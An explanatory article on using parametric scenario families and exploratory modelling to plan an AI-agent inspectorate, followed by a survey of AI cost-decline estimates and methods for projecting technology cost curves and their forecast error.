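# Parametric scenario methods for AI futures with uncertain cost curves

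## Single stories, forecasts and scenario families

Parametric scenario methods are ways of planning with a model whose inputs are uncertain. An analyst identifies the unknown quantities, such as how fast the cost of artificial intelligence (AI) will fall and how fast its abilities will grow, and gives each one a range. Running the model for many combinations of values produces a set of possible futures, each with known inputs. Decision-makers can then check a plan against the whole set before they commit to it. The methods developed in military analysis and environmental policy, and their application to AI is recent.

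### A decision that depends on two rates

Suppose a government is considering an inspectorate to test AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, before hospitals, banks and power companies rely on them. Passing the law, recruiting staff and building test facilities will take four years. The country will need the inspectorate once agents can finish sixteen working days of skilled work without help, at a price ordinary organisations will pay. If the government starts too late, hospitals will run untested agents for years. If it starts too early, it will pay inspectors who have little to inspect and buy test equipment designed for agents that are obsolete by the time the inspectorate opens.

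Some invented round numbers show how the timing works. Say that today's agents manage one day of such work, so that the length has to double four times. Say also that the sixteen-day agent, when it first appears, costs a hundred times too much, and that its price then falls by the same factor every year. If the length doubles every *d* years and the price falls by a factor *f* each year, then

years until the country needs the inspectorate = 4*d* + ln(100) / ln(*f*)

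The first term is the time that four doublings take. The second is the time that a price takes to shrink a hundredfold. Two values for each rate give four futures:

| Length of task doubles every | Price falls each year by a factor of | Years until needed | An inspectorate begun today is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 | 3 | 1 year late |
| 3 months | 3 | about 5 | 1 year early |
| 12 months | 10 | 6 | 2 years early |
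| 12 months | 3 | about 8 | 4 years early |

### Three ways to plan

A planner could write out one row of the table as a single narrative, a detailed story of how the future unfolds with one value for each uncertain quantity. AI 2027, a month-by-month account that a group of forecasters published in 2025, is a well-known example. Stories help people to picture a world unlike their own, and sometimes they influence politics. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study from the American policy research organisation RAND, gives the example of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), whose picture of a world without wildlife helped to start the environmental movement. But such stories usually get important details wrong, and a reader of one story learns nothing about the paths it leaves out. The study also cites psychological research which found that people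 prefer plots built around one dramatic event to plots in which small changes accumulate. A story about a price that falls steadily for four years may therefore have little appeal, even though that fall may determine when the inspectorate has to open.

A forecaster would estimate the date instead, with a range or a probability attached. RAND (2025), in a report with the Centre for Future Generations, gives 2030 to 2040, or possibly earlier, as a plausible window for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. With a probability for every row of the table, the government could multiply the loss from each start date in each future by that future's probability, add up the results for each start date and choose the one with the smallest expected loss. Few methods do better when the probabilities have a solid basis, and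 Lempert and colleagues grant that formal decision analysis is then the only logically consistent way to decide.

A ten-year window is less useful. For a programme that takes four years to build, the right start date could be anywhere from now to 2036. A date also doesn't show what led to it. "Five or six years" fits both middle rows of the table. In one, sixteen-day agents exist after a year but stay expensive for another four, so only rich firms and governments run them, and a small team that visits a few large users might be enough. In the other, nobody has such agents for the first four years, but everybody has them by year six.

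A scenario family keeps those worlds separate. It is a set of futures that an analyst generates by varying named parameters, so each future has known coordinates, here a doubling time and a yearly fall in price. (Scenario planners also use "family" for a handful of contrasting stories, which need not have coordinates.) Four futures are enough to illustrate the idea, but Lempert and colleagues recommend hundreds to millions. The coordinates let the government find where a plan fails. Beginning today fails in one corner of the table, where both rates are fast, and officials can then discuss how plausible that corner is and what it would cost to insure against it. Officials who expect slow progress and those who expect fast progress can each find their own future in the set, which makes it easier for them to work from the same analysis. However, the futures in a family are less vivid than a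 single story, and the family does not by itself show how likely the bad corner is.

### Deep uncertainty

The choice between a forecast and a scenario family depends on how much people know about the probabilities. Lempert and colleagues use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. The inspectorate could face all three problems. One adviser thinks that AI capability grows smoothly, while another expects AI to speed up its own development. Advisers who share a model may still disagree about whether a three-month doubling time is likely. The finance ministry worries about an idle inspectorate, while the health ministry worries about untested agents in hospitals. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI describes disagreement about timelines, capabilities and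 risks as a frequent feature of debates on transformational AI.

The record of long-range expert forecasts gives some reason for caution. In 1964 T. J. Gordon and Olaf Helmer used the Delphi method to ask a panel of experts what the world would look like in 2000. In this method, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Lempert and colleagues count eight specific projections for 2000, seven of which failed, including regional weather control and mining on the Moon. One panel's misses over 36 years are weak evidence about a forecast of AI prices two years ahead, for which recent data exist. Uncertainty about the same quantity can become deep as the forecast horizon extends from two years to twenty.

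Lempert and colleagues also argue that parties with a stake in the outcome will tend to pick the probabilities that favour the policy they already want, so the dispute moves from the policy to the probabilities. That seems right, but a government that waits is still acting as if the fast corner were unlikely, even if no one has stated a probability. Climate researchers have long argued over whether to assign probabilities to scenarios.

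Doubt about *d* and *f* is parametric uncertainty, meaning the analyst trusts the equation but doesn't know which values to put into it. Structural uncertainty is doubt about the equation itself. The inspectorate formula holds both rates constant and adds the two waiting times as though one didn't affect the other. If cheap AI speeds up AI research, the doubling time shrinks over time, and no constant value of *d* will reproduce that curve.

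World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), shows why a model's structure matters. Its 149 equations and tables tracked population, industry, food, resources and pollution for up to a century, and its runs strongly tended to end in collapse. Economists objected that the model left out prices. In a market, a scarce resource becomes more expensive, and people use less of it or find a substitute. However many times an analyst ran World3 with different growth rates, no run could show a price rise, because the equations did not include prices. Lempert and colleagues therefore want analysts to vary a model's structure as well as its parameters, though they admit that this is harder to automate. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 project proposal on the forum LessWrong, warns that if several policy institutes plan with versions of one base model,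 they become more likely to make the same mistakes at the same time.

### Sorting the problem into four parts

Robust decision making (RDM) is a method for testing strategies across many futures, finding where they fail and revising them. Its users first sort what they know under four headings, abbreviated XLRM. Exogenous uncertainties (X) are factors outside the decision maker's control. Policy levers (L) are the actions that make up a strategy. Relationships (R) are the links between factors, usually written as equations, and measures (M) are the standards by which people judge the outcome. The inspectorate needs a much shorter list than the one Lempert and colleagues drew up for their study of economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century.

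| Part | Growth and the environment, in Lempert and colleagues | The inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| X: uncertainties | Economic growth; how fast innovation cuts pollution per unit of output; how resilient the environment is; how well future leaders respond | The doubling time *d*; the yearly price factor *f*; how overpriced the first sixteen-day agents are |
| L: strategies | A pollution tax that speeds up innovation; near-term limits on the growth of emissions | Begin now; wait two years; begin with a small team and expand it when prices reach a set level |
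| R: relationships | The equations of a simple world model called Wonderland | The formula for the wait, and the four-year building time |
| M: measures | Improvement in income, lifespan and environmental quality, with four different weightings | Years in which organisations use untested agents; money spent before there is anything to inspect |

A choice of X and R fixes one future, and adding a strategy from L gives the analyst a complete run to score against M. Sorting the elements this way is useful even before any runs are computed, because it shows what a disagreement is about. Two officials who disagree about the start date may find that they expect the same rates and differ only over how many millions in wasted spending would be as bad as a year of untested agents.

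Whether a factor is an uncertainty (X) or a lever (L) depends on who is deciding. A small country that buys its AI from abroad can't control how fast prices fall each year, so for it the decline is an uncertainty. A large AI developer sets some of those prices, and a government that controls the export of advanced chips can slow the decline for others, so for them the decline is partly a lever.

### Where the methods came from

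Herman Kahn, who worked at RAND in the decades after the Second World War, brought the word "scenario" into planning. He combined quantitative forecasts with imaginary accounts by people living in the future. He reportedly took the name for these accounts from Hollywood, where the studios had switched to "screenplay". Companies later turned scenario writing into a group exercise in which participants pick the most important and most uncertain forces and write three or four contrasting stories around them. Managers at Shell had thought through an oil price collapse before it came in the early 1980s, and the company adjusted more nimbly as a result. Lempert and colleagues accept that such exercises widen people's view of the future, but they object that any choice of three or four stories is arbitrary and that the exercise provides no systematic way to compare policies.

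Computer models of war led to a different approach. *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992), a note for the US Army, describes an imaginary combat simulation whose builders include every detail that might matter. It grows to several million lines of code and hundreds of thousands of inputs. Its operators can run only a few cases and struggle to explain the results. The project eventually collapses, and work begins on a successor. Bankes did not blame size, since very large engineering models of nuclear explosions and airflow had worked well. Their users could check the predictions by experiment, whereas users of a combat model cannot repeat a world war to test it.

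The following year, Bankes's *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (RAND, 1993) distinguished two uses of models. Consolidative modelling combines the known facts into one model and uses it as a substitute for the real system. Exploratory modelling runs a model many times under different assumptions. Each run is an experiment that shows how the world would behave if its assumptions were right, and the analyst looks for conclusions that hold across all the plausible versions of the model rather than for a best prediction. In the earlier note, Bankes compared the computer to a blackboard, which helps people work out an argument but adds nothing to its authority.

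*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* combined exploratory modelling with the scenario planners' habit of considering several futures. Lempert and colleagues used a computer to generate large numbers of futures and searched for strategies that did reasonably well across a wide range of them. They presented the work as a demonstration; the model was too simple and the list of policies too short to support real advice. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) still argues that prediction-based methods can undermine trust and hinder good decisions when uncertainty is deep.

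Meanwhile, climate researchers were building integrated assessment models (IAMs), which combine a model of a physical or technical system, at first the climate, with a model of the economy. Researchers needed these models to compare climate policies. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for decades or centuries and power plants run for decades, so a comparison has to track emissions, warming and economic damage together for a century or more.

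AI strategy has many stories and forecasts, but *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* says its author had not yet seen computational exploratory modelling in the field. Anyone who uses this method must choose a limited number of models and cases from infinitely many, which RAND's *Validation of exploratory modeling* (1994) calls the method's central problem. The analyst must start with the decision the analysis is meant to inform, because it determines how far ahead to look and which outcomes matter. The analyst must then choose which rates to vary and over what ranges, which model will turn those rates into futures, and what weights, if any, to give the futures.

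## Measuring how fast AI becomes cheaper

In the inspectorate example, the waiting time depended partly on *f*, the factor by which the price of a sixteen-day agent falls each year. Published estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper range from about 1.4 to 900 times a year, and some AI costs are rising. If the agent starts out a hundred times too expensive, the gap closes in two years if the price falls by a factor of 10 each year, but takes almost nine years if the factor is 1.7. Much of the spread in estimates comes from researchers measuring different quantities, so a planner has to choose the quantity before choosing a number.

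### Five quantities behind "the AI cost curve"

People who talk about "the AI cost curve" may have any of these in mind:

- Price per token. AI companies charge for the text that a model reads and writes. They count it in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and post a price per million.
- Cost at fixed capability, meaning the price of reaching a given level of performance, followed over time.
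- Frontier cost, meaning the price of running the best system available at each date.
- Training cost, which a developer pays to create a model before anyone uses it.
- Price per unit of effective compute, meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method needs a third of the calculations for the same result, the same chip provides three times as much effective compute.

The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses. Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, so they can have a lower price per token than an older model and still cost more per task. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, defines expenditure at a fixed score as the least spending needed for a model to reach that score. This measure is undefined for a model that never reaches the score, even if its tokens are cheap.

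These quantities can move in opposite directions in the same month. Paid token use rose 79% from October to November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). The average price, weighted by volume, fell 39%, and total spending rose 8%. Meanwhile, renting GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, became more expensive. The average price can fall even if no company cuts its prices, because buyers can switch to cheaper models.

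### Price per token

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collects 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year. Buyers got better value mainly when a new model arrived at roughly the price of a weaker one. An index that follows each model's own price misses that gain.

Economists deal with this problem by using a hedonic index, which estimates how price depends on quality and then measures the price change at constant quality. Zhu estimated each model's capability from 4,605 benchmark scores (a benchmark is a standard test for AI models) and fitted

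log(price) = α + β · capability + δ(month) + error

The month term δ tracks the price of a given level of capability. That price fell by about 40% a year (a factor of 1.7), with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. It fell in steps, with half of the decline coming in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026, the price did not fall.

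Zhu's result is sensitive to which benchmarks make up the capability scale. Six of them showed patterns consistent with models having seen the test questions during training. When Zhu dropped those six, the ranking of the models barely changed, but two of the three versions of the index fell less than half as fast. A price index depends on how far apart models are in capability as well as their ranking, and benchmarks measure the distance much less reliably than the ranking. Across all the versions, the index falls by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4 per year.

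In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) used weekly sales records from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. They estimated that quality-adjusted prices fell about 70% a year, or by a factor of 3.3, and they too found that the fall came from new models rather than price cuts. Their data start in 2024, a year earlier than Zhu's main window, and their buyers can switch models by changing one line of text. Usage may explain part of the difference. Across 56 models with recorded OpenRouter usage in 2025, Zhu found that prices fell by a factor of about 7 a year when all models had equal weight and about 22 when heavily used models had more. That sample is small and covers one marketplace, but it suggests that an average over everything on sale understates the gain to buyers who shop around.

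Token price trends also differ between the cheaper and more expensive ends of the market. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) divides 60 price records from 2020 to 2026 into three tiers and fits an exponential curve to each. In the economy tier (under $0.50 per million input tokens), prices halved every 1.1 years. In the middle tier ($0.50 to $5), they halved every 1.55 years. For flagship models (above $5), the curve explained only 3% of the variation across twelve records, so prices had almost no exponential trend. Du attributes this to the premium that companies charge for reasoning models. The premium was 83 times the price of other models in the third quarter of 2024. It vanished in early 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 entered at $0.55, but was back at 23 times one quarter later.

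Du's half-lives can't stand in for *f*, because they describe what companies charge within a price band, with no adjustment for quality. Price itself defines the tiers, so a flagship model whose successor sells for $4 drops out of the flagship group, and the flagship trend doesn't include the fall in price. Du also illustrates the middle tier with a path that begins with GPT-4 at $30, far above that tier's ceiling. The flagship result is still a good reason not to draw a smooth curve through the price of top models, since a single competitor's launch can move that price twentyfold.

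### Cost at fixed capability

The relevant price for the inspectorate is that of a particular ability. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), an MIT study, measured the cost of reaching a given score on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions), mock papers for the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (software engineering tasks).

The token prices came from archived copies, dated April 2024 to November 2025, of the website of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Where several companies sold the same model, the lowest price was used. The number of tokens each model used on each benchmark came from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Multiplying the token price by the number of tokens gave the cost of a complete test run. Each change in a model's price added a data point. GPQA-Diamond has the most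 data, with 138 points from 93 models, and SWE-bench Verified has the least, with 21 points from 19 models.

Gundlach and colleagues then fitted this equation to each benchmark separately:

log(cost of the test run) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · *t* + error

Here *t* is time in years. The logit of a score *s* is ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log cost for a given score, so with natural logs the cost falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. The main sample excludes any model that an earlier model beat on both score and cost, on the grounds that a cost-conscious buyer would not choose it.

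| Benchmark | Data points in main sample | Cost falls each year by a factor of (90% interval) | Same estimate with no models left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 53 | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 3.8 |
| Mock AIME | 42 | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 7.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | 1.6 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the result as prices falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The evidence for this is reasonable on science and mathematics questions. On software engineering, the benchmark closest to the long tasks that agents do, the interval is so wide that it includes a price rise.

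How fast the cost falls also depends on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their GPQA-Diamond score and followed the cheapest ones in each group. The cost fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest-scoring group, but only 1.7 in the lowest. A scenario family that applies one *f* to every ability would therefore make the cost of old abilities fall too fast and that of new ones too slowly. A sixteen-day agent would be new when it first appeared, which suggests that its cost would fall at closer to the faster rate for its first year or so, although the evidence comes from exam questions.

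Epoch AI had earlier published a much wider range. It tracked the price of the cheapest model that matched various older models on six benchmarks, and found that the price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. For matching GPT-4 on the science questions, the price fell by a factor of 40 a year. The finding covers April 2023 to March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

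The figure of roughly 900 times a year comes from extrapolating a line through only four models in Epoch AI's data, spanning seven months. In May 2024, a buyer who wanted GPT-4o's score on the science questions paid $7.50 per million tokens for GPT-4o itself. By December, a small model called Phi 4 reached the same score for $0.12. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last. The slowest figure, 9 times a year, comes from six models on a coding benchmark, spanning eighteen months.

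Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their estimates are lower than Epoch AI's. They priced whole test runs, which captures the extra tokens that reasoning models use, whereas Epoch AI compared prices per token. Their data begin in April 2024 and so exclude the first year of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. They also fitted each line to nearly ten times as many models. All three reasons support using the lower range for planning.

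In September 2026 Epoch AI revised its estimate, reporting that the price of AI was falling by a factor of 13 each year. Zhu says the new method extends the earlier one to the cost of completing tasks, across different models, reasoning settings and token budgets, with data since 2023. The revision removes the main objection to the 9-to-900 range and brings the two groups' estimates close together.

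Zhu's much slower figures remain hard to reconcile with 5 to 13 times a year. Averaging over all models is only part of the explanation, because even the prices of the cheapest models above a set level of capability fell just 1.6 to 2.3 times a year in Zhu's data. Zhu set those levels by the models on sale in January 2025, and prices tend to fall slowly at less demanding levels. The fall may also have slowed after 2025. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price per completed task, but that test covered only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate of 13 times a year, so it can't refute that estimate. An analyst who builds a family today should probably let *f* go as low as 2.

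### Frontier cost and training cost

Setting a record score has become more expensive even as the cost of reaching any fixed score has fallen. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their three benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. If the price per token falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many tokens, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. Only five to seven models per benchmark set a record during the period, so the range is rough, but the cost clearly rose.

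Higher spending also accounts for some of the apparent progress. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost per test run constant, the yearly improvement in GPQA-Diamond scores fell by roughly half. The effect was much smaller on the other two benchmarks. A planner who takes a capability trend from record scores and separately assumes falling costs may be counting the same gain twice.

Economists and forecasters disagree about whether advanced AI will remain expensive to run. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that it will. His argument concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. Ord holds that this training helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so users benefit only if they pay for more tokens on every task. A developer can spread the cost of training over millions of users, but each new task adds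 its own running cost. Ord also estimates that it would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more computation at the time of use. He bases this on an OpenAI chart in which 100 times more computation in use raised a mathematics score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more training raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

Jean-Stanislas Denain replied in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). He accepts that new abilities often need long outputs and that the bill can be large at first. But he objects that Ord looked only at models that were the best available at release, which leaves out how cheap the same ability becomes later. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. The newer model charged more per token,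 but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. If costs fell tenfold a year, a job that an agent completes for $50,000 would cost $500 two years later. Denain also thinks the 10,000 figure is weak, because OpenAI's chart has few points and no numbers on its computation axis, and better training methods can change the slope.

Denain's argument is stronger for any ability that stays the same. Hospitals that want today's agent can wait for its price to fall. But his argument doesn't apply to users who always need the newest system, such as a company whose rivals have it or a government defending its networks against attackers who have it. Those users face a high price again with each new model, and the measurements of frontier cost support Ord. Denain also cites another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who points out that in both cases a high initial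 price matters less if a person would charge more for the same work.

Training costs have risen too. Good figures for training alone are scarce, but compute spending gives a rough idea of the scale. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending is quadrupling each year, and OpenAI's is tripling. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they don't measure how fast the price of a training run is rising. Training costs also vary widely between developers. Du puts the cost of training GPT-4.5 at $340 million and DeepSeek-V3 at $5.4 million, mostly because GPT-4.5 needed about 115 times as much computation.

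### Algorithms, hardware and competition

An analyst extrapolating a falling price needs to know why it fell. AI prices can fall because better algorithms do the same work with fewer calculations, better chips make each calculation cheaper, or competition reduces sellers' profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues separated these three causes by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, so its price should stay close to what it costs to run. For these models, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on GPQA-Diamond and 4.7 a year on the mock AIME.

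Dividing by the yearly improvement in hardware leaves a little over 3 times a year for algorithms on both benchmarks. The rest of the fall, for all models together, is the part that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to competition. Their figures multiply out as follows:

| Benchmark | Algorithms | Hardware | Competition | Total yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.2 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 5.3 |
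| Mock AIME | 3.3 | 1.43 | 2.5 | 11.7 |

The hardware figure is slightly doubtful. Gundlach and colleagues assume that costs drop by 30% a year, which is a factor of 1.43, but the title of their source refers to a 30% improvement in performance per dollar, which is a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 would raise the share attributed to algorithms to a factor of about 3.5. Du finds that hardware contributed nothing and that software and design account for the whole fall. That calculation attributes to technology whatever its other terms leave unexplained, which may include changes in profit margins.

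The size of the competition factor matters for how long prices keep falling quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues pointed out in an earlier LessWrong post that price cuts from competition stop once prices reach the competitive level, while technical progress can continue for longer. If competition stopped lowering prices on the AIME questions, they would fall by a factor of 4.7 a year instead of 11.7, and a hundredfold drop would take three years instead of less than two. A price war can also push prices below cost temporarily, after which they may rise again. Zhu warns that subsidies and strategic pricing may have left list prices far from cost.

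Hardware gains depend on the supply of chips as well as on their design. Supply was tight in the autumn of 2026. *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026) reports that the cloud company raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia GPU models by 17% to 21% from 1 October. Rents can also fall, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of supply. Even the current rent is uncertain. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an hour on Nvidia's H100 chip cost $2.74 in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. An analyst who mixed the two measures could mistake that gap of almost 30% for a year of change.

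Measures of raw calculation may also understate how much new chips help agents, which depend heavily on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Developers can make algorithmic gains by training small models to imitate the answers of large ones (distillation), by designing models that use only some of their parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each token, or by training models to reason more briefly. Denain expects that models below some size will be too small for general agent work, however well developers distil them. He adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. If so, the measured fall in prices overstates how quickly dependable agents become cheap, and an inspectorate that relied on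 benchmark prices would open too early.

The LessWrong post estimates that algorithmic progress makes training about 3 times more efficient each year. Hardware adds a factor of 1.3 to 1.4, so the price of effective compute for training falls by a factor of about four each year. Models of AI progress often use this price because it determines how much a fixed research budget can achieve.

### Which parameter suits which decision

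A scenario family can include several of these quantities if each has its own range. If competition has caused much of a fall in price, the analyst can give its contribution an uncertain end date and let the decline from technical progress continue.

| Parameter | Measured change per year | Period | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted price of a model already on sale | Falls about 7% (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | Budgeting for a service that will keep using the same model |
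| Average token price, adjusted for quality | Falls 1.4 to 2.4 times (Zhu); about 3.3 times (Zhang and colleagues) | January 2025 to July 2026; 2024 to 2026 | Economic statistics; forecasts of AI spending across an economy |
| Cost at fixed capability | Falls 5 to 10 times (Gundlach and colleagues); 13 times (Epoch AI) | April 2024 to November 2025; 2023 to 2026 | When a known ability will spread to ordinary users, as with the inspectorate |
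| Frontier cost | Rises 3 to 18 times (Gundlach and colleagues) | April 2024 to November 2025 | Who will be able to afford the best systems; public access to them |
| Developers' compute spending, as a rough guide to training cost | Rises 3 to 4 times (Epoch AI) | Estimated in November 2026 | How many companies can stay at the frontier; which developers to regulate |
| Price per unit of effective compute | Falls about 4 times (algorithms and hardware combined) | Mostly 2024 to 2025 | Modelling how fast AI research itself advances |
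| GPU rent | No steady trend; up 17% to 21% at one supplier (Scott) | October 2026 | Whether to buy or rent chips for a public computing facility |

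## How far ahead a cost curve can be projected

A government that needs four years to build an inspectorate has to use past rates to judge what AI will cost several years from now. How far it can extend a trend depends on how long the trend has lasted and how much prices fluctuate around it. Researchers have tested projection methods on chemicals, transistors, solar panels and dozens of other products. For years, most of the influential projections for solar panels put future costs far too high.

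### Two laws of falling costs

Gordon Moore, a former head of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a fixed percentage each year:

cost after *t* years = cost today × e^(−μ*t*)

The rate μ is the natural log of *f*, the yearly factor in the inspectorate formula, so a price that falls tenfold a year has a μ of 2.3.

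Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing. It ties cost to cumulative production, meaning the number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative production)^(−ω)

Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−ω). With an ω of 0.32, for example, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%.

The two laws give the same forecast while cumulative production grows at a steady rate. If its logarithm rises by *r* each year, μ = ω*r*. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested both laws on 51 products and technologies and found that they performed about equally well, because production of many of these had grown exponentially.

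Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when production growth changes. Suppose cumulative production has doubled every year and the cost has fallen 20% a year. If a government then buys enough to make cumulative production double twice in one year, the cost falls 36% that year under Wright's law but still 20% under Moore's. If everyone stops buying, the cost stays the same under Wright's law but keeps falling under Moore's. A buyer who believes in Moore's law can therefore wait for a lower price. Under Wright's law, somebody has to pay for the expensive early units, which is the usual argument for subsidising a young technology.

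Past data rarely show which law is right. Lower prices lead people to buy more, so falling costs may partly cause growth in production rather than result from it. Costs also fall for reasons outside an industry, such as discoveries elsewhere. When production grows smoothly over time, statistics can't separate its effect on cost from the effect of time.

Production data from the Second World War offer a way to avoid both problems. The American armed forces ordered what they needed for the war with little regard to price, and production rose and then fell. Ford's output of M-20 armoured cars peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the hours of labour per car kept falling. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, collected 152 monthly series on labour productivity and cost data for more than 500 military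 products. They attributed about half of the fall in costs to production experience and half to the passage of time. Products varied widely around that average, so it is a weak guide to any single technology.

Unlike the war data, AI sales data make it hard to tell whether greater use lowers prices or lower prices increase use. When token use jumped and the average price fell in November 2026, cheaper AI may have attracted the extra use. It is also unclear whether to measure AI's cumulative production in tokens sold, chips installed or computation spent on research. For now it is simpler to project AI prices against time, though a pause in deployment might slow their fall.

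### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong a Moore's law forecast is likely to be. They model the log of the cost as a random walk with drift, which means it changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. The effect of each shock lasts, so if the cost falls unusually far one year, the next year's change starts from that lower cost.

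The forecaster averages the last *m* yearly changes and extends that average *t* years ahead. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks arrive every year, and if *s* is the standard deviation of one year's shock, *t* years of them add a variance of *s*²*t*. The estimated trend is also slightly wrong, with a variance of *s*²/*m*. That mistake repeats every year, so after *t* years it contributes *s*²*t*²/*m*. Together:

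variance of the error in log cost = *s*² (*t* + *t*²/*m*)

Five years ahead, the standard deviation is √(5 + 25/30) ≈ 2.4 times *s* with 30 years of data and √(5 + 25/2) ≈ 4.2 times *s* with two years of data.

| Years ahead | Multiple of *s* with 2 years of data | With 5 years | With 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

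These multiples apply to the log of the cost, so they affect the cost itself more than they appear to. An *s* of 0.5 lies between Farmer and Lafond's figures for solar panels (0.15) and DNA sequencing (0.83). At that value, with 30 years of data, the price five years ahead has about a two-in-three chance of landing within a factor of 3.3 of the forecast. With two years of data, that factor is 8.

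Forecast error comes from future shocks and from uncertainty about the trend. The two contribute equally when the forecast horizon is as long as the record, and beyond that, uncertainty about the trend contributes more. For a price series that began two years ago, the two are equal at a horizon of two years.

Collecting prices more often doesn't make the estimated trend more accurate, even if it yields thousands of AI prices over two years. The average yearly change depends only on the first and last prices in the record, so 24 monthly changes give the same trend as two yearly ones, with the same error. The monthly changes do help the analyst estimate *s*.

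### Testing the formula

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting from past dates. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each from six years of prices and up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Good and bad years tended to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond's fitted correction for these runs raises the five-year multiples from 2.4 to about 3.2 and from 4.2 to about 4.9.

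They also forecast the price of solar panels from 2013, when it was $0.82 per watt. Their trend, a decline of 10% a year, implies about $0.30 in 2023. The typical price that year was $0.26 (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026, *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*). The two studies adjust for inflation to different years, but this makes little difference. The forecast was this close partly by luck, since its standard error at ten years was about a factor of two.

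The test was easier than real forecasting because Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 of their 66 technologies for showing no statistically significant fall in cost. One of these was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Someone forecasting a young technology doesn't yet know whether its costs will fall, as they did for solar panels, or rise, as they did for nuclear power. Even among the technologies that remained, costs more than 11 years ahead tended to fall slightly less than forecast.

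### Where AI prices depart from the model

The formula holds if the average rate of change and the typical size of the shocks stay the same, the shocks are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, and the product does not change. AI prices probably violate all of these conditions to some degree.

The changing rate of cost decline is the most serious problem for the inspectorate. If the cost of an ability falls more slowly as the ability ages, as Gundlach and colleagues' figures suggest, projecting the trend from the sixteen-day agent's first year will underestimate its later price.

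AI prices also fall in jumps when a competitor launches a cheap model, but these jumps matter less for long forecasts. Farmer and Lafond found in simulations that unusually large shocks mainly increased errors at short horizons, and they found little sign of such shocks in their own data.

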